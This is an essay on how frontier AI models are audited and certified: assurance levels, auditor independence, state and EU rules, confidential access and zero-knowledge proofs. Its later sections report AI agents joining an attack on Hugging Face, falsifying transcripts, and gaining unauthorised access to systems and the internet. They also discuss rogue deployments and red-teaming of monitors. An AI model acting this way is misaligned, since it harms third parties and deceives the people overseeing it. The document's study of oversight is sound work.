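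In a review, which is common for half-year accounts, the auditor gives *limited assurance*. The auditor mainly questions managers and looks for inconsistent figures, then concludes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

The same two forms would work for the 1% claim.

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the model complies with at most 1% of requests from the agreed source."
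- **Limited assurance:** "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model complies with more than 1% of such requests."

An auditor could sign the first statement with 95% confidence after drawing 10,000 fresh requests and finding no more than 83 failures. An auditor who had only read the provider's test report and asked a few questions could honestly sign the second. A hurried reader would probably take both to mean that the model passed.

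Accountants also have detailed rules for what correct accounts look like and long practice in deciding which errors are large enough to matter. AI safety has no equivalent yet, so an auditor who offers reasonable assurance about a model must also describe the standard the model met.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 examine

Companies that sell software already display labels from outside assessors, and AI providers use some of the same ones.

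A SOC 2 report describes how a company protects the systems and data it handles for customers. An accountancy firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months.

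A good Type 2 report is useful evidence about who could log in to the servers that hold a model's weights, if the company included those servers in the audit's scope. It does not show how the model responds to requests for help making a nerve agent.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct the problems it finds. A certifier checks that these processes exist and that people follow them. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider could accept a 5% failure rate after a properly documented assessment and keep its certificate.

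*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a newer product that pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This product comes closer to examining behaviour. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so Desai has a commercial interest in this growing market.

### What a useful summary states

A reader can judge a summary only if it describes the work as well as the result. The table shows how an auditor might describe both for the 1% claim.

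| Item | Example | What a reader might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Complies with at most 1% of English requests from a named source, using a named grader | The model is safe in general |
| System version | The public identifier of the weights and system prompt | Later versions and other products passed too |
| Access | Queries with the filters off, and a sample of test logs | The auditor saw everything |
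| Methods | The auditor ran 10,000 fresh requests and reread the provider's other tests | The auditor repeated all the tests |
| Exclusions | No fine-tuning, tools or internal models | The auditor looked at these and found nothing wrong |
| Assumptions | The provider's logs are complete | The auditor checked that they were |
| Date | Tests ended on 14 November; the conclusion lapses if the weights or prompt change | The result still holds |

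The summary should also state who paid and whether the provider could change or block the text. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that includes the reasoning and recommendations. The public could get a shortened or redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one.

METR's two 2026 assessments of Anthropic's models meet much of this standard. The one in the Claude Fable 5.1 system card states its access, time limit and scope. Its weakness is that METR could not disclose one source, so readers can't tell how much the conclusion depended on it.

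METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the reasoning behind a certificate matters. A certificate reading only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been true, but it would have left out how weak METR found Anthropic's main argument.

### When the audited company is the customer

Auditors usually work for the company they audit, and they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues add that when AI developers grant confidential access, they typically do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can strongly influence the timing and scope of the audit and what the auditor publishes.

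Some of the best evidence on payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and these factories cut their pollution.

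The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Chimney smoke is also easier to re-measure than a company's safety culture. But the result is evidence against the idea that professional pride is enough to keep auditors honest.

A provider that can choose its auditor can shop for a lenient one. Suppose half of the models that seek a certificate meet the 1% limit, and an auditor passes 95% of those and 10% of the rest. A certified model then has a 90% chance of meeting the limit. If every provider can try up to five such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only a pass, 41% of the models that fail to meet the limit are certified anyway. The chance that a certified model meets the limit falls to 71%. A provider that already knew which auditor was lenient would need only one attempt.

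Control over publication has a similar effect. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's review, but readers can't tell how many reviews, if any, other companies have suppressed. Auditors could announce each audit when it starts, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared.

### The label on a breast implant

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU. As part of the approval process, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system. PIP was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

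According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

The court held that the rules then in force gave TÜV no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but that TÜV had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices and tests on samples.

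Patients understandably took the mark to be about the implant, but TÜV had mostly examined the manufacturer's paperwork. People can easily make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They can also make it with any AI audit that relies on the provider's own description of its tests, since a dishonest provider can prepare the documents as PIP did.

### What "formally verified" covered

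A label can mislead even when it refers to mathematics. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets a written specification. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examined two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, libcrux and hpke-rs. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) quotes the marketing for libcrux, which promised "the highest level of assurance".

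Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification had not caught. Nine were in code outside the verified part, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains one of the four. At one point in an encryption standard, the program has to turn a compressed number *x*, stored in *d* bits, back into a larger one by calculating

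3329*x* / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest whole number.

A program that works in whole numbers rounds a quotient by adding half the divisor, 2^(*d*−1), before it divides and drops the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse operation. For *x* = 0 and *d* = 1, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832.

The program that people ran did this step correctly, so this error did not harm users. A finished proof would have exposed the mismatch between the program and its specification. But the software that builds the library accepted the module's proof without checking it, and the documentation listed the module as verified. Another module listed as verified contained a "proven" statement that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit, which can hold only 0 or 1.

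In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist replied to the first findings. Bhargavan stressed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the code repository documents which modules are verified, and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software responded by publishing its account of the specification errors.

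Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security services and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen. This matters less than usual because the code is public and anyone can check the errors. Readers of a summary certificate for a secret model could not settle a dispute this way.

Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed significantly in how they documented the gaps, ran their proofs and explained their scope. The documentation matters because a gap does less damage when users know where it is.

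The problem also affects cryptographic certificates for AI models, because a reader who relies on a "formally verified" proof system is relying on a summary of what its makers verified. FlashProve's team was open about the limits of its Lean proofs, but a less scrupulous team could exploit such limits. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five flawed programs that passed their functional tests and went through a verification tool's translation step without a warning.

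### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose protections against these failures. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and jobs at AI companies. They would also choose the measures and criteria themselves instead of only confirming the company's selection.

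An accreditation programme would certify auditors for particular kinds of work. A non-profit body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This body would follow the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

Commercial audit firms want rules too. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established firms stand to gain from rules that keep newcomers out. Several of the people behind the proposals by Brundage and colleagues also have a stake in the market, because they work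 for organisations that assess AI models. These interests are a reason to examine the details of an accreditation scheme closely, but the case for some independent check on auditors doesn't depend on who makes it.

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest providers. The US state laws on frontier AI apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the high end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic audit is about 0.1% of that. A small company might not be able to afford the same fee, and Desai concedes that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps.

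A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. Many of those who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the companies that build them, so a long waiting period between company and auditing jobs would exclude some of the best candidates. If the period is too short, auditors could favor a company they hope to work for next.

The inspecting body can be captured as well. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, and the firm used them to improve its files before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and over cheating in its internal exams. An inspector of AI auditors would need to guard its inspection plans as carefully as examiners guard test questions.

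### What governments require

Most governments that regulate frontier AI still accept the provider's own account of its tests, at least in the first instance.

| | Must the provider hire an outside auditor? | Main evidence | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies have agreed to, by 31 December 2026 | Reports to a committee of the company's board | None |
| EU AI Act | Not under the Act itself | Technical documentation for the regulator | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
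| California | No | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Public summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

#### The White House Accord

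The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) includes six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Because the outside auditor assesses the company's controls, a favourable report need not include a figure for how often a model fails.

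The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement.

In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies may also hire them a month before the standards exist, and the companies write those standards themselves. Desai, who has a commercial interest in the matter, complains that the Accord does not define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. The complaint is still serious, because a company could meet the deadline by hiring almost anybody.

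#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model.

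A provider can demonstrate compliance by following an official code of practice. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already judged safe enough and for providers that searched and found nobody suitable. A provider that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate compliance in some other adequate way. A zero-knowledge proof could form part of that evidence, but it has no special status under the Act.

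Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that in California, by contrast, similar disclosures go to the public instead of to regulators. A regulator that can demand the documents needs a public certificate less than customers do.

#### California and New York

California's Senate Bill No. 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* have almost the same disclosure rules. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It appears that a developer can lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

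Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Neither specifies how a developer should back up a result. A provider could publish a cryptographic certificate with its summary, but a plain paragraph would meet the same requirement.

Legislators in California and New York considered going further by requiring yearly audits. A 2025 draft of California's law would have required outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The final law doesn't require them. New York's original act required a yearly audit and a published, redacted report, but an amendment removed both requirements, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

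California has since begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws signed in September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

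#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer still hires its own auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to please its client.

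The Illinois law will in effect produce a summary certificate every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework it wrote itself. A company with a lax framework could therefore receive a clean report.

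The auditor will see much more than the public. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer has to hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents it published with redactions, though it can set security and confidentiality rules for handling this material.

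## Giving auditors confidential access instead

A provider can give an auditor access to its model while keeping it secret from the public. Illinois takes this approach by requiring developers to hand over the unredacted text of their safety documents. The same approach can cover weights, unreleased models and internal records, provided the auditor can examine them without taking copies away.

### How the access works

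In the most traditional arrangement, the auditor goes to the provider. The two sides sign a contract that sets the questions, the dates and what the auditor may publish. The auditor works in a secure room or on a monitored laptop, reads records, runs tests and interviews staff. The provider checks the draft report for secrets. Casper and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues add the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers. Their members may read confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest.

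An auditor can also get de facto white-box access remotely, through an interface that returns internal signals, such as the activity of one layer, but not the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that some of these signals could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of inputs *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*.

Suppose *W* has a single row, (*w*₁, *w*₂), and the auditor can see both *x* and *y*. The input (1, 0) gives *y* = *w*₁, and the input (0, 1) gives *y* = *w*₂. In a step with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 sufficiently different examples reveal every weight, and a single text of 4,096 tokens could supply them all. Casper and colleagues therefore want the provider to be able to object to a particular request and somebody else to rule on the objection.

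A third option is to run the auditor's own tools on the weights inside a secure enclave.

1. The provider gives the auditor a mock model with a similar structure.
2. The auditor builds and corrects its tools on the mock model.
3. The auditor sends its tools to the enclave, and the provider sends its weights.
4. The tools run, and a filter releases only results of an agreed kind, such as one score per test.

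If the filter releases one kilobyte per run, copying a 13-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight would take 26 million runs. But a useful description of the model's design might fit in one kilobyte, so the filter protects the weights better than the design. Google's 2026 trial put test questions into an enclave but didn't include tools that read a model's internal activity, so this arrangement has had less testing than the others.

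After any of these audits, the auditor can give a full report to the company's board or a regulator and publish a redacted version. The auditor can also tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can learn | What could leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Anything the provider agrees to show, including answers from staff | Whatever the auditor remembers or writes down | Skilled people's time on both sides |
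| Remote interface | How the model works inside, and what it does after extra training | The weights, if the interface returns too much | Building and policing the interface |
| Tools in an enclave | Only what the tools measure | Small facts through the filter, or everything if somebody breaks the enclave | Custom engineering, plus a few per cent more computing |
| Full report with a redacted public version | Nothing extra, but a board or regulator can act on the details | The full text, through any of its readers | Time spent negotiating redactions |

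### What deeper access has changed

Most of the public examples involve METR. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a draft of an internal review, and interviews with key employees. For the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR got answers to more than two dozen questions and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which nobody could do from the public version alone (METR, 2026). A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, with substantial access to the systems, and found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the report's main claims (METR, 2026).

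METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. An auditor limited to public products could not have tested those models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

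The companies had no right to veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. They could also redact non-public details, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR did its best-documented on-site work after an incident in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigation covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI defined. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.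 OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, while the private report had more than 100.

The investigators concluded from the raw reasoning that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

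OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice after METR raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a word they had thought referred to a project phase was an agent's name. They still could not run the internal model most involved in the attack, and they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The Decoder reports that METR said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

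Preparing for an outside investigation can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information.

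Government institutes also get more access than ordinary users. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute reported in August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute might not have seen this behaviour with the safeguards on.

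Testing a model without safeguards can harm outsiders even if nothing leaks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after four incidents, then resumed them with more security. One outside partner had built all the tests involved in the incidents, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

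### Whether a trusted auditor exists

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues object to relying on a trusted auditor on grounds of availability, cost and the risk of leaks.

The 2026 cases show that providers can find an auditor they trust, since four rival companies let METR test their internal models during the same month. It is less clear that a sceptical public can find an auditor it trusts. METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some of its judgements. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader who already suspects the companies has some reason to discount such a report. Capable auditors also still seem scarce, because the same organisation appears in nearly every case.

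Proofs are cheaper when the question is narrow. At Sable's rate, proving the result of a 10,000-prompt test would cost roughly $80, compared with $400,000 in API credits for the OpenAI investigation. But no proof could have shown why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Leading companies can afford such an investigation, while a small provider that only needs to certify a test score has more reason to choose a proof.

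METR's experience supports the worry about leaks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a METR researcher's badly secured app and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no access to confidential material. In May, METR became the target of a sustained campaign by attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, those barriers failed when a bug in a public METR tool exposed unpublished data, including some output from confidential models that METR had stored in the wrong database. An independent researcher reported the bug before anyone is known to have exploited it. METR (2026) believes that nobody took sensitive information in either the March or the May incident, but calls both near-misses.

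Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle companies' secrets. Financial auditors have confidentiality clauses, formal training and regulators who can punish misconduct. AI auditors also sign confidentiality agreements, but enforcement in their profession is much weaker. A leak can also do longer-lasting harm in AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights can keep using them.

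However, auditors don't need their own copy of the weights, and working on-site can keep other sensitive data off their servers too. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

Certificates can reveal secrets too. ZkAudit hides the weights and training data but discloses the model's architecture (its layers and how they connect). METR puts architecture information in its most sensitive category. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong reason to control where auditors work and what they take away, but a weaker reason to replace them with proofs.

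### Proofs as evidence for an auditor

Confidential access moves the public's trust from the provider to the auditor. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in the proof system and in the link between the proof and the audited files. They present ZKMLOps, a framework that lets companies produce these proofs as a routine part of developing and running a model.

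In one example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank commits to the model and proves that it calculated a particular score from approved data. Before issuing a compliance certificate, the auditor still has to check where the approved data came from, whether the bank proved the statement the regulator cares about, and whether the bank really uses the committed model.

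Scaramuzza and colleagues also examine when a full zero-knowledge proof is worth the extra computing time. For a scoring model with only 110 weights, making the proof takes about 0.6 seconds, over 100,000 times as long as calculating the score. They recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor asks about one result and may need to check the evidence again months later. For a service that produces a constant stream of results, they prefer to prove a random sample, or to use an enclave if both sides trust the hardware. Another option, multi-party computation, splits the work between organisations, which must not collude and may have to exchange gigabytes of data for each result.

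This advice is sensible, but the measurements behind it are limited. The largest model tested had 3.5 million weights, and the figures for enclaves and multi-party computation come from other papers. The team used streams of only 300 results to estimate the average computation needed when one result in 1,000 is proved. For one model, this average was lower than for running the model with no proofs, probably because none of the streams included a proof.

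By this reasoning, a full proof suits the 1% claim, because readers may want to check the result much later, and sampling suits the ongoing check that customers receive the certified model.

### Using both in one audit

A provider and an auditor could combine proofs with confidential access as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, and regularly adds commitments to its test logs.
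2. The auditor works on site, confirms that the committed model is the one in use, trains a copy further to bring out hidden abilities, reads the logs and interviews staff.
3. The auditor draws fresh test requests, and the provider proves how the committed model answered them.
4. The auditor grades the answers and publishes a report that includes the proof and identifies the conclusions that rest on the auditor's judgement.
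5. The provider later proves that a random sample of customers' answers came from the committed model.

A reader who distrusts the auditor can then check that the answers came from the committed model. If the auditor also publishes the answers, or uses a grading program whose result the provider can prove, the reader can check the failure rate too. The reader still depends on the auditor to assess the company's conduct.

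Proofs also help when a provider has a good reason to withhold something, such as medical records in its training data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A provider with a legitimate reason could offer a proof about the records instead, and the auditor could decide whether the proof was enough.

Commitments to logs would address a weakness in the 2026 investigations, where Anthropic overlooked some of its own transcripts and METR needed a fuller set from OpenAI. A provider that committed to each log on creation could not secretly delete or edit it later. The auditor could also draw transcripts at random from the committed list instead of accepting the provider's selection. Commitments would not reveal activity that the provider never logged, nor would they correct a transcript that an agent had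 falsified before the provider committed to it.
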